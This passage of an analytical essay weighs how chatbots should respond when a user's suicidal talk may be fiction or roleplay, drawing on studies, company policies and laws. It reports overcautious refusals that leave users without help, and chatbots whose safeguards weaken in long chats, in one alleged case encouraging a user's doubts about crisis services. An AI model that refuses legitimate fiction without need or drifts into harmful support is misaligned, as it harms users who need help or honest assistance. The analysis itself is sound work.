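The invitations to talk became rarer as the conversation continued, and by the seventh turn the model was only 16% as likely to offer one as on the first. When the seventh message disclosed past self-injury, Judd and colleagues estimate the chance of an invitation at 0.8%, with a plausible range of 0.1% to 3.5%. But over the same turns the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk, with the odds rising by 62% about every two turns.

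The researchers consider this withdrawal a hazard because a user may take it as stigma and stop looking for help. They also cite evidence that asking about suicide in a clinic doesn't cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. However, no users at risk took part, so the study shows a departure from clinical practice but doesn't show that it harms users. Each message also added a risk factor, so the study can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from the effect of greater risk.

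Newer chatbots may withdraw less. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined how 11 chatbots replied after users turned down a suggestion to seek help. In a sample of 200 replies, the chatbots offered to continue the conversation in 53% to 61% and asked about the user's safety in 50% to 63%, depending on which of four language models judged them. These figures aren't directly comparable with the therapists' 14%, because the situations and judges differed. Still, 39% to 47% of the replies didn't offer to continue, even though the user had just declined other help.

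### OpenAI's rerouting

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that moves sensitive messages to another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said this model is designed to handle such subjects with extra care (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system decides message by message, so it may switch models in the middle of a chat, and ChatGPT says which model is active if the user asks.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI first presented this kind of routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", but Turley described it as covering any sensitive or emotional topic. That is a much lower threshold. Paying users were angry that they could not turn the switching off or easily tell when it happened, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

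Rerouting may disrupt a conversation even though the user still gets an answer, and perhaps a better one. A person who has confided in one model for months may notice a change of voice just when she says something painful, and a writer may find that a character suddenly talks differently. The change would matter little in a conversation about tax. Turley's statement gives no figures on how often the system switched for users who were not in distress, or on whether users in distress got better answers. The complaints show only that some users disliked the switching.

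### Police welfare checks

Alerting another person can lead to a police visit. Tang and colleagues note that when an American crisis line detects imminent risk, it may trace the caller's location and send officers without the caller's consent. The woman who had lost a parent said this made her reluctant to call 988. Giving a user a helpline number can therefore cause some of the same fear, although the user decides whether to call.

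A therapist in the study said that when she has to report a client's suicidal intent, the client often feels she has broken their trust, and some say they won't confide in her again in case she calls the police. She can usually work to repair the relationship over later sessions, but she doubted that an AI could.

This is testimony from two people, and better evidence is hard to find. There seem to be no good public figures on how often police checks prompted by online messages find someone in danger, find someone who was only writing fiction, or end badly. Any company that plans such alerts is guessing at their biggest downside.

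### Whether people use helpline prompts

The case for showing helpline numbers freely depends on whether anyone uses them. None of the 53 people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept referring them to one. One respondent grew frustrated by the repeated referrals and went to sleep. Over half had never tried a helpline, so the group may have been unusually reluctant to use one.

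Search engines have shown such notices for longer. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) analysed searches on Bing and Google in four places. Of the users who clicked on a notice, 38.6% later searched for suicide again, compared with 40.1% of those who didn't click, a difference that could easily be chance. People who choose to click may differ from people who don't, so a second comparison is more useful. In Hong Kong and Taiwan, Google showed notices and Bing did not, and users of the two engines later searched for suicide methods at about the same rate. The notices apparently did no harm, and any change they made in searches was small. But people can ring the number on the screen without clicking, and search records would not show those calls. One author worked for Microsoft, which owns Bing.

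The Dutch helpline 113 has tested whether a tailored message gets more people to contact it. About 3,800 people a month complete its online test for suicidal thoughts, and 70% of them score as severe, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Van der Burgt and colleagues randomly assigned 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts and little wish to call. Half saw a message that answered their own reason for not calling, and the rest saw general advice. Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of those who saw the tailored message used a direct link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the others. The tailored message made people say they were slightly more likely to call later, but the researchers could not check whether they did.

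A third is still far more than a tenth. Perhaps having to choose between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", as everyone in the trial did, prompts more people to act than a number in the corner of the screen. Or perhaps people who volunteer for a trial and finish it are more willing to click. The most common reason people gave for not calling was that their problems weren't serious enough (27%). Another 11% were afraid that others would find out.

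*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* also suggests that the way help is presented matters. Many people who searched for suicide-related terms clicked on a prevention advert, even though the same page probably showed a hotline banner. Many then called the hotline from the advert's website. But *Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients* cites research in which suicidal people found formal online help impersonal and sometimes felt hopeless afterwards.

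The evidence is better for people who do call. All nine studies of telephone crisis lines in the review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reported less suicidal distress after the call. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, since people tend to call when they feel worst. In a study described in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, 41.9% of American callers whom a crisis line had referred to health care followed through on the referral. Calling therefore seems to help, but people who see a banner often don't call.

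### A rule for the threshold

These costs can be turned into a threshold. Let *q* be the chance that a particular user is at risk. If the system intervenes, it makes a mistake only when the user is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − *q*) × *C*_false. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *q* × *C*_missed. Intervening is cheaper when

(1 − *q*) × *C*_false < *q* × *C*_missed,

which rearranges to

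*q* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_missed).

*C*_missed is what a person at risk loses because the system did not make this particular intervention. It doesn't include harm that the intervention would not have prevented. If she would have ignored the banner, she lost nothing by not seeing it, even if she later came to serious harm. If the intervention would have hurt her, for example by teaching her never to mention suicide again, that harm reduces *C*_missed. If the harm exceeds the benefit, the system shouldn't intervene even if it is certain that she is at risk.

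The table applies the rule to a banner and to an alert sent to another person. The costs are invented, and one unit is the annoyance of one unnecessary banner. The last three columns use the chances of risk worked out earlier for a user who asks for Anna's letter after giving no sign of risk (0.03%), making one disclosure (17%) or making several plain ones (79%). Those chances also rest on invented assumptions.

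| Intervention | *C*_false | *C*_missed | Threshold | 0.03% | 17% | 79% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banner | 1 | 99 | 1% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alert to another person | 300 | 700 | 30% | No | No | Yes |

The user in the middle, at 17%, should see a banner, but nobody should call her sister. A company that used one threshold for both interventions would get one of them badly wrong. If it sent alerts at 1%, then among 100 users exactly at that threshold, it would alarm the families of 99 who were safe, causing 29,700 units of harm for a benefit of 700. If it showed banners only at 30% or above, the user at 17% wouldn't see one. The expected harm of not showing her a banner is about 17 units, compared with less than one for showing it.

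On these figures, a user who asks for the letter without any earlier sign of risk should not see a banner. Showing one would be justified if it helped a person at risk at least 3,328 times as much as it harmed a safe one. Anthropic's decision to show a banner for fiction about suicide makes sense if the company believes the ratio is roughly that high, or if it thinks the risk in such requests is above 0.03%.

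The rule works only if the detector's score is a real probability, and often it isn't. Training examples often contain a far larger share of disclosures than real traffic does, so a company would have to check the scores against a reviewed sample of real conversations before using the rule.

The threshold also depends on whose losses go into the formula. A company can be sued over a missed disclosure, while a false alarm mostly harms the user. A California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and Tang and colleagues worry that such rules encourage standard responses that are easy to defend in court. A company that counts only its own losses will set the threshold lower than its users would want.

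### Whether to flag everything

A missed disclosure is usually worse than a false alarm. A novelist who sees a banner she didn't need loses much less than a suicidal person who needed help and got none. But that doesn't mean a detector should flag everything, because a low threshold produces many false alarms for each missed disclosure it prevents. Perhaps 0.15% of a general chatbot's users are at risk, so flagging every user would be worthwhile only if *C*_missed were more than 666 times *C*_false.

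A more reasonable version flags every message that mentions suicide or self-harm. In the earlier example of a million messages, it would flag 1,860, of which 500 (27%) would be real disclosures. Using the invented figures above for how bad each error is, 27% is easily enough to justify a banner but not quite enough to justify an alert.

One plausible objection is that people stop noticing warnings they see too often. A novelist who has closed thirty banners may well close the next one on a night when she needs it. But none of the studies above followed users long enough to show this. The frustrated respondent in Ajmani's survey shows that repetition can annoy someone in distress, which doesn't establish that people stop noticing warnings.

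Another objection is that human reviewers can only read so many flags. The Ash researchers raised their judge's threshold because the clinicians couldn't keep up. Suppose staff have time to read only 500 flags from the million messages, chosen at random. The detector described earlier raised 930 flags and found 450 of the disclosures, so staff would reach about 242 people at risk. If it flagged every mention, it would miss nobody, but staff would reach only about 134. They could avoid most of this loss by starting with the highest scores, so the objection is strongest against systems that give reviewers only a yes or no.

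The most serious objection is that users learn to keep quiet. This can happen even when the detector is right, since the people most likely to learn this are those who really do have suicidal thoughts. The evidence is a few interviews and forum posts, too little to estimate how many people react this way. But the therapist's clients and the forum user describe much the same reaction, which is what one would expect from people who turned to a chatbot because they feared judgement.

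Supporters of flagging everything can reply that a banner has almost no downside. It doesn't overload reviewers or stop the conversation, and Cheng and Yom-Tov found no sign that helpline notices do harm. But their study measured later searches, and people don't confide in a search engine as they do in a chatbot, so banners could still make some chatbot users more guarded.

The mild annoyance of a banner also isn't enough to justify a low threshold, because the threshold depends on how the harm of showing an unnecessary banner compares with the harm of omitting a useful one. The same study found little sign that the banners do any good. Suppose only one in 1,000 people at risk who see a banner gets help they would otherwise have missed. For the threshold to be 1%, that help would have to be worth 99,000 times the annoyance of an unnecessary banner. That ratio seems reasonable when the help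 may save a life. The same reasoning doesn't support refusals, blank replies or calls to the police, because each can do a safe user far more harm than a moment's annoyance and can leave a person at risk worse off than before.

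## What a system can do when it cannot tell

A chatbot that can't tell whether a user is a novelist or someone in danger still has to reply. It can ask the user, write the story without certain details, step out of a roleplay or show a banner. The company that runs it can also have a person review the conversation and perhaps alert somebody. Most of these responses can be combined, and some work tolerably well even when the system has guessed wrong about the user.

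### Asking the user

The simplest way to find out whether someone is thinking about suicide is to ask. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes a method called QPR ("question, persuade, refer"). It trains members of the public to ask people whether they are thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan, to persuade them to accept help, and to direct them to it. One person consulted for the primer wondered whether a chatbot could do the same.

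Asking about suicide does not appear to cause suicidal thoughts, though many people fear it will. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies of adolescents and adults, and asking did not lead to a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts in any of them. Later meta-analyses also found no such harm. But in these studies a clinician or researcher usually asked the question, often with help at hand. The results therefore support a chatbot that asks once and responds sensibly to the answer, but offer much less support for one that asks a novelist after every chapter.

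The wording matters because a question can suggest an excuse to the user, as ChatGPT's offer to help with a piece of writing allegedly did for Adam Raine. "Is this for a story?" could do the same. "Are you having thoughts of ending your own life?" doesn't mention fiction, and the woman who is writing a real story and also wants to die can answer it truthfully.

She can also lie. Saltz and Leibowicz write that many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation, so a "no" is weak evidence. To illustrate with invented figures, take the user from the earlier example, who had a 17% chance of being at risk when she asked for Anna's letter. Suppose 60% of people at risk would deny it, and 98% of safe people would truthfully say no.

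| Her answer | Chance that she is at risk |
|---|---|
| Before the question | 17% |
| "No" | 11% |
| "Yes" | 80% |

The question is worth asking mainly because some people say yes. If she says no, the chatbot should keep treating her much as it did before. A company that assumed everyone who said no was safe would miss most of the people at risk in this example.

### Writing the story without the method

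When a chatbot can't tell whether a user is writing a novel or is in danger, it can write a scene about suicide and leave out how the character does it. Readers need to know what the character felt and how her death affected her sister, but they rarely need usable details of the method. Most writers therefore lose little, and a person in danger who only claims to be writing a novel doesn't get information that could hurt them.

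OpenAI trains its models to do something similar on many subjects, using a method it calls "safe completions", which it describes as giving a partial or general answer where the full detail could be unsafe. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for its models, uses self-harm instructions as an example of harm a model could do simply by obeying a user.

A crime writer who wants an accurate post-mortem gets a vaguer chapter and may have to consult a pathologist. That seems a reasonable trade-off. Cases where the text itself is dangerous are harder.

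A farewell letter usually doesn't mention a suicide method, so a chatbot that removes only method detail would write the whole letter. In her interview with Frances, Ursula Whiteside quotes Sophie Rottenberg's mother, who says that Sophie asked her chatbot therapist to improve her final note so that it would hurt her family less. A check for dangerous information would presumably have found nothing wrong with that request. Yet the chatbot may have made a painful task easier, when the difficulty of explaining herself to her parents might have made Sophie hesitate.

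For message 1, a chatbot could write the letter as part of a scene in which Anna starts it, crosses out a line and gets up to feed the cat, and her sister reads a few sentences of it a week later. A novelist could use this scene, but it would be hard to use as a real note. Some novelists do want the complete letter, and the chatbot could reasonably write it if there is no other sign of risk. If the user wants it signed with her own name and addressed to her own sister, the chatbot should decline and ask her directly about suicide. It could still help her tell her sister how she feels now.

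Whiteside also wants chatbots to avoid language that romanticises suicide, such as "going home". According to his mother's lawsuit, Sewell Setzer's last exchange with a chatbot was about coming home. Such language contains no instructions, and good novels use plenty of it, so a complete ban would damage serious fiction. A chatbot could avoid it in scenes where the user speaks in the first person and still use it in the third, but that rule wouldn't protect a girl who writes about herself as "she".

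### Stepping out of a roleplay

In message 2, the chatbot could stay in character as the ship's doctor and ask the captain what is wrong without spoiling the game. But the captain's answer would still be part of the story, so it wouldn't be reliable evidence about the user. To find out about him, the chatbot has to say plainly that it is stepping out of the role and speak to him directly.

The system can step out of the story in two or three sentences, saying that it is pausing because of the captain's last line, asking whether the user has such thoughts himself, and offering to continue afterwards. The offer is important because if stepping out always ended the game, regular players would soon learn which lines to avoid, including the players who meant them.

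OpenAI's rules allow for this. They rank instructions by authority, and those at the top level, called "root", override anything a user asks for. Many root instructions concern physical harm to people. "Stay in character" is a user's instruction, so it ranks well below them. The same document mentions a problem that affects long games. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, ChatGPT cuts the history and keeps the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was cut. If a player made a disclosure in the first week, the model might no longer have it when the captain speaks.

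Whiteside recommends that chatbots keep repeating that they are machines. If a user has lost track of the fiction, as Jonathan Gavalas allegedly had, a chatbot that steps out of it also needs to say that the mission, the ship or the marriage is invented.

The evidence for stepping out of the fiction is indirect, since the interventions that Weilnhammer and colleagues found helpful didn't interrupt fiction. The downside for a player who is well is an interruption, which he will mind more the fifth time than the first.

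### Showing a banner and carrying on

A system can show a banner without interrupting the conversation. Anthropic says in its published protocol that the classifier behind Claude.ai's banner looks for users at risk, fiction about suicide, and people who want advice on helping somebody else. It also says that Claude should remain supportive and encourage the user to contact other people, so the banner isn't meant to replace the reply.

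A banner is also a weak referral. Clinicians distinguish it from a "warm handoff", in which the person who first hears about the problem connects the patient directly to the next source of help. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A chatbot could come closer to a warm handoff by staying in the conversation while the user calls. Whiteside suggests offering to help someone in acute crisis get through the next ten minutes, and giving them calming steps to follow during the call.

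The banner also doesn't change what the chatbot writes. A finished farewell letter is just as usable with a helpline number above it, so a company that relies on banners still has to decide what its model may write.

### Human review and alerts

In May 2026, OpenAI began to let adult users of ChatGPT nominate somebody whom it may alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps:

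1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If an automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages her to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way. It contains no quotations from the chat.

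The feature extends an existing one that alerts parents to signs of acute distress on a teenager's linked account.

Human review makes sense before an alert because a mistaken alert does much more harm than an unnecessary banner. A reviewer who sees that the letter belongs to chapter nineteen can stop the alert. But OpenAI describes no step in which the reviewer talks to the user, so the reviewer has little beyond the text the detector used. OpenAI concedes that an alert may not match what the person is going through, and its announcement gives no figures on how often reviewers reject one.

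Telling the user first is the best part of the design. It lets a novelist explain and someone in danger call her sister herself. But someone in danger may also respond to the warning by falsely claiming to be writing a novel, so the reviewers should give an explanation first offered after the warning about as much weight as a denial.

Although an hour is fast for human review, it is a long time in an acute crisis, which is one reason ChatGPT continues to recommend helplines. The feature also helps only people who have signed up. People who turned to a chatbot because they feared judgement are presumably the least likely to nominate anyone.

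OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect users' privacy. Saltz and Leibowicz surveyed the main AI companies in February 2026 and knew of none that referred these cases to the police or connected users directly to human support.

### What better instructions change

A chatbot might respond badly to a disclosure because it fails to recognise it or because it lacks guidance on how to respond. To separate these explanations, *Risk and Refusal* tested eight language models on up to 3,247 real social media posts, most of them about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, under four conditions. In the first, the model received a general instruction to be kind and helpful. In the second, it also received labels describing the risk, such as signs of loneliness or of feeling like a burden. In the third, it received no labels but had a response protocol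 that clinicians had helped to write. In the fourth, it had both the labels and the protocol.

The protocol has three levels. At the "crisis" level, the model sends a brief reply that names the concern, gives emergency and helpline numbers, urges the person to contact someone they trust, and ends by asking whether they are safe. It offers no coping exercises or other advice. At the "elevated" level, it responds to what the person shared and checks on their safety, for example by asking about thoughts of suicide. At the "standard" level, it helps with the request and doesn't bring up suicide unless the post calls for it.

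A separate model, GPT-5-nano, checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as overlooking the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. The table shows the share of replies with at least one fault for four of the eight models when they answered posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts.

| Model | Post only | With labels | With protocol | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
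| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

Labels made some models more willing to engage but no safer. Llama's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but more of its replies had faults. On a smaller set of posts from X, labels made Gemma-3-27B less likely to overlook someone's distress, but its rate of inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. Some of these replies recommended irrelevant resources, and others escalated unnecessarily.

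The protocol alone significantly reduced faults in 22 of 24 comparisons (eight models on three sets of posts), and with the labels added, it did so in all 24. The protocol also reduced refusals in the models that refused most. Suppressing the internal pattern behind refusals in two of the models almost eliminated explicit refusals, but faulty replies became more common in five of six comparisons.

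Such large improvements deserve some caution. A language model marked the replies, and the list of faults and the protocol are probably based on the same idea of a good reply, so some of the improvement may only show that the models learned to match the marking criteria. Each model also replied only once to each post, so the test did not measure the effect of repeating the same brief crisis reply, which might help the first time but seem cold by the tenth.

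The most useful result for ambiguous messages is that models given only the protocol, which had to choose the level themselves, did nearly as well as models that were also given the labels. But the posts were not framed as stories. The protocol's criteria concern what "the writer" expresses, and they are easy to apply when the writer is talking about herself. By those criteria, message 1 would probably count as standard, so the novelist would get her letter and no helpline number. Message 5 could be standard or crisis, depending on whether the girl's wish is the writer's own. The elevated level, which prompts the model to check on the person's safety, seems the most sensible choice for message 5, although the researchers designed that level for posts in which people speak for themselves.

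### Company rules for adults and teenagers

Anthropic and OpenAI both let adults write fiction about suicide. Anthropic adds the banner, and its protocol rules out content that promotes or facilitates suicide or self-harm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that by default the model should not give instructions for suicide, but should help an adult with a fictional story that depicts a suicide.

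The companies differ most over teenagers. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be 18 or older, so its protocol has no separate rule for minors, and a 15-year-old who lies about her age is treated as an adult. ChatGPT is open to teenagers from age 13. Altman wrote that it would not discuss suicide or self-harm with them, even in a creative writing setting.

OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec in December 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes extra care around self-harm and suicide, safer alternatives, and encouragement to seek trusted support offline. According to SQ Magazine, the limits also apply to prompts with a fictional or educational framing. "Extra care" and "safer alternatives" allow more discussion than Altman's statement does. Under a lenient reading, ChatGPT could discuss a sad poem with a 14-year-old and help her decide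 whom to show it to.

The stricter rule has a reasonable basis. Self-injury is much more common among adolescents than among adults, and a teenager can't use a pretext to get around a rule that ignores the framing. But the rule also affects a pupil writing an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* and a girl who can mention her despair only through a heroine. The rule should help her most, but she would take a flat refusal to mean that mentioning her despair is unwelcome even when she does it indirectly.

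The rule will also affect some adults. OpenAI is introducing a model that estimates users' ages, and when the model isn't confident, ChatGPT applies the teenage settings until the user proves they are an adult. ChatGPT could therefore refuse to help a 40-year-old novelist with her chapter because it can't tell how old she is, even though it hasn't mistaken her for someone in crisis.

### What the law requires

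Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. From July 2027, they must report each year how many referral notices they have issued and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. A similar New York law requires operators of AI companions to detect expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services.

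Neither law sets out what an operator should do when the words belong to a character. Read literally, California's duty to prevent suicide content could cover the letter Anna leaves for her sister, though a court might well read it more narrowly. It is also unclear whether a user "expresses" suicidal ideation when he types the captain's line. The California law exempts some video game characters, but only if they can't discuss mental health or self-harm, so the exemption doesn't cover a scene like the captain's.

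An operator that can't tell whether a user is in crisis has good reason to show the notice. California lets injured users sue, and showing a notice has almost no downside for the operator. The annual figures also won't show how many notices went to people writing fiction, because the law requires operators to report how many notices they showed, but not how many were warranted. A later law could require operators to review a sample of notices and report the results for fiction and roleplay separately.

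### Whether to end the conversation

Kristie Carrier, whose 24-year-old daughter died by suicide, has asked a court to make OpenAI automatically end conversations in which a user talks about self-harm, according to Hindustan Times' *'Maybe this is the end'*. Her lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT at first referred her daughter to crisis lines but, after updates meant to make it sound more human, supported her doubts about those services and encouraged her to keep talking. OpenAI says it trains its systems to guide people with thoughts of self-harm towards professional help.

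The best argument for ending the conversation is that nobody can yet rely on what a chatbot will say in the hundredth message. OpenAI admits that its safeguards can weaken in long chats. If the lawsuit is accurate, the early replies were acceptable and the harm came later, from a conversation that an automatic stop would have cut short. A stop is also easy to test and, once triggered, doesn't depend on the chatbot's judgement. Ending the chat might prompt the user to talk to a person, and even an interruption could help, because the most intense suicidal feelings often pass within hours or days.

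On the other side, Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off somebody in crisis abandons them and may itself be a harm. The user may have told nobody else. Within a minute, she can open another chatbot, perhaps a less careful one, or return to the same one and say her question is for research. Crisis workers try to keep people talking until those people reach help, and Saltz and Leibowicz conclude that a chatbot that shows a hotline number and stops isn't necessarily giving adequate support. They wrote the primer for a workshop at OpenAI's offices, and the Partnership on AI's members include AI companies, which have a commercial interest in longer conversations. But clinicians already favored staying in contact long before chatbots existed.

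Part of the dispute comes from different uses of the phrase "hard stop". McBain, in a passage that Saltz and Leibowicz quote, uses it for a reply that only refers the user to a helpline. Carrier wants the conversation to end. Whiteside, in the interview with Frances, wants hard stops on encouraging harm, which limit what the chatbot may say. She also wants the chatbot to help the user reach someone. A company could adopt her rule without ending the conversation as Carrier wants.

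Ending conversations automatically also has a practical problem. In the earlier example of a million messages, a fairly good detector was wrong about half of the users it flagged. If every flag ended a conversation, the system would cut off about as many safe people as people at risk, most often where the meaning was unclear. This would be bad for a novelist and worse for the girl in message 5. Continuing the conversation with firm limits on content therefore seems the better default.

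The argument for ending the conversation is stronger when a user has plainly disclosed a plan and the chatbot has already begun to go along with it. Even then, a company could remove the old conversation's influence without leaving the user alone, by passing her to a fresh model given only a summary of the risk and a brief protocol like the crisis level in *Risk and Refusal*. Testing whether users do better after this than after an automatic ending would be difficult, because companies rarely learn what happens to users after they close the chat.

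### One message from an adult and from a teenager

Message 5 reads, "Help me with a short story about a girl who wishes she could fall asleep and not wake up. She has my name for now."

Suppose the user is 34 and has said nothing else that suggests risk. A good reply would agree to help and draft an opening with no method or death in it, perhaps about how tired the girl is and who has noticed. It would then step outside the story, mention the name, and ask whether the user has had the same wish herself. A banner could appear next to the reply. Alerting another person would be out of proportion based on this message alone.

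If she says she only needed a name, the chatbot can continue and needn't ask again unless something changes, such as her requesting a farewell letter in that name. If she says "sometimes", it should ask whether she has those thoughts now and whether she has thought about acting on them, and encourage her to tell someone. It can also offer to return to the story, since that is how she managed to raise the subject. If she ignores the question and asks for the next paragraph, the chatbot has learned very little, but it could write the paragraph and have the girl's friend in the story ask how long she has felt this way.

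Now suppose she is 15 and her ChatGPT account is linked to her mother's. Under the rule as Altman described it, ChatGPT would not write the story. It could still say it is glad she brought this up, explain that it can't write about this subject with her, ask the same direct question in simpler words, and offer to help her work out what to say to an adult she trusts. That would be much better than a refusal followed by a phone number. Under the softer reading of the rules, it might also ask what the girl in the story would want someone to know.

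A reviewer with only this message would have little reason to alert her mother. If the girl then wrote that she felt this way most nights and had begun to think about how to do it, an alert would be much easier to justify, and ChatGPT should tell her about it before her mother receives it. ChatGPT should also ask whether she is safe at home, because neither a detector nor a reviewer can tell from a short story whether her mother is the person she most needs to confide in or the reason she is writing.
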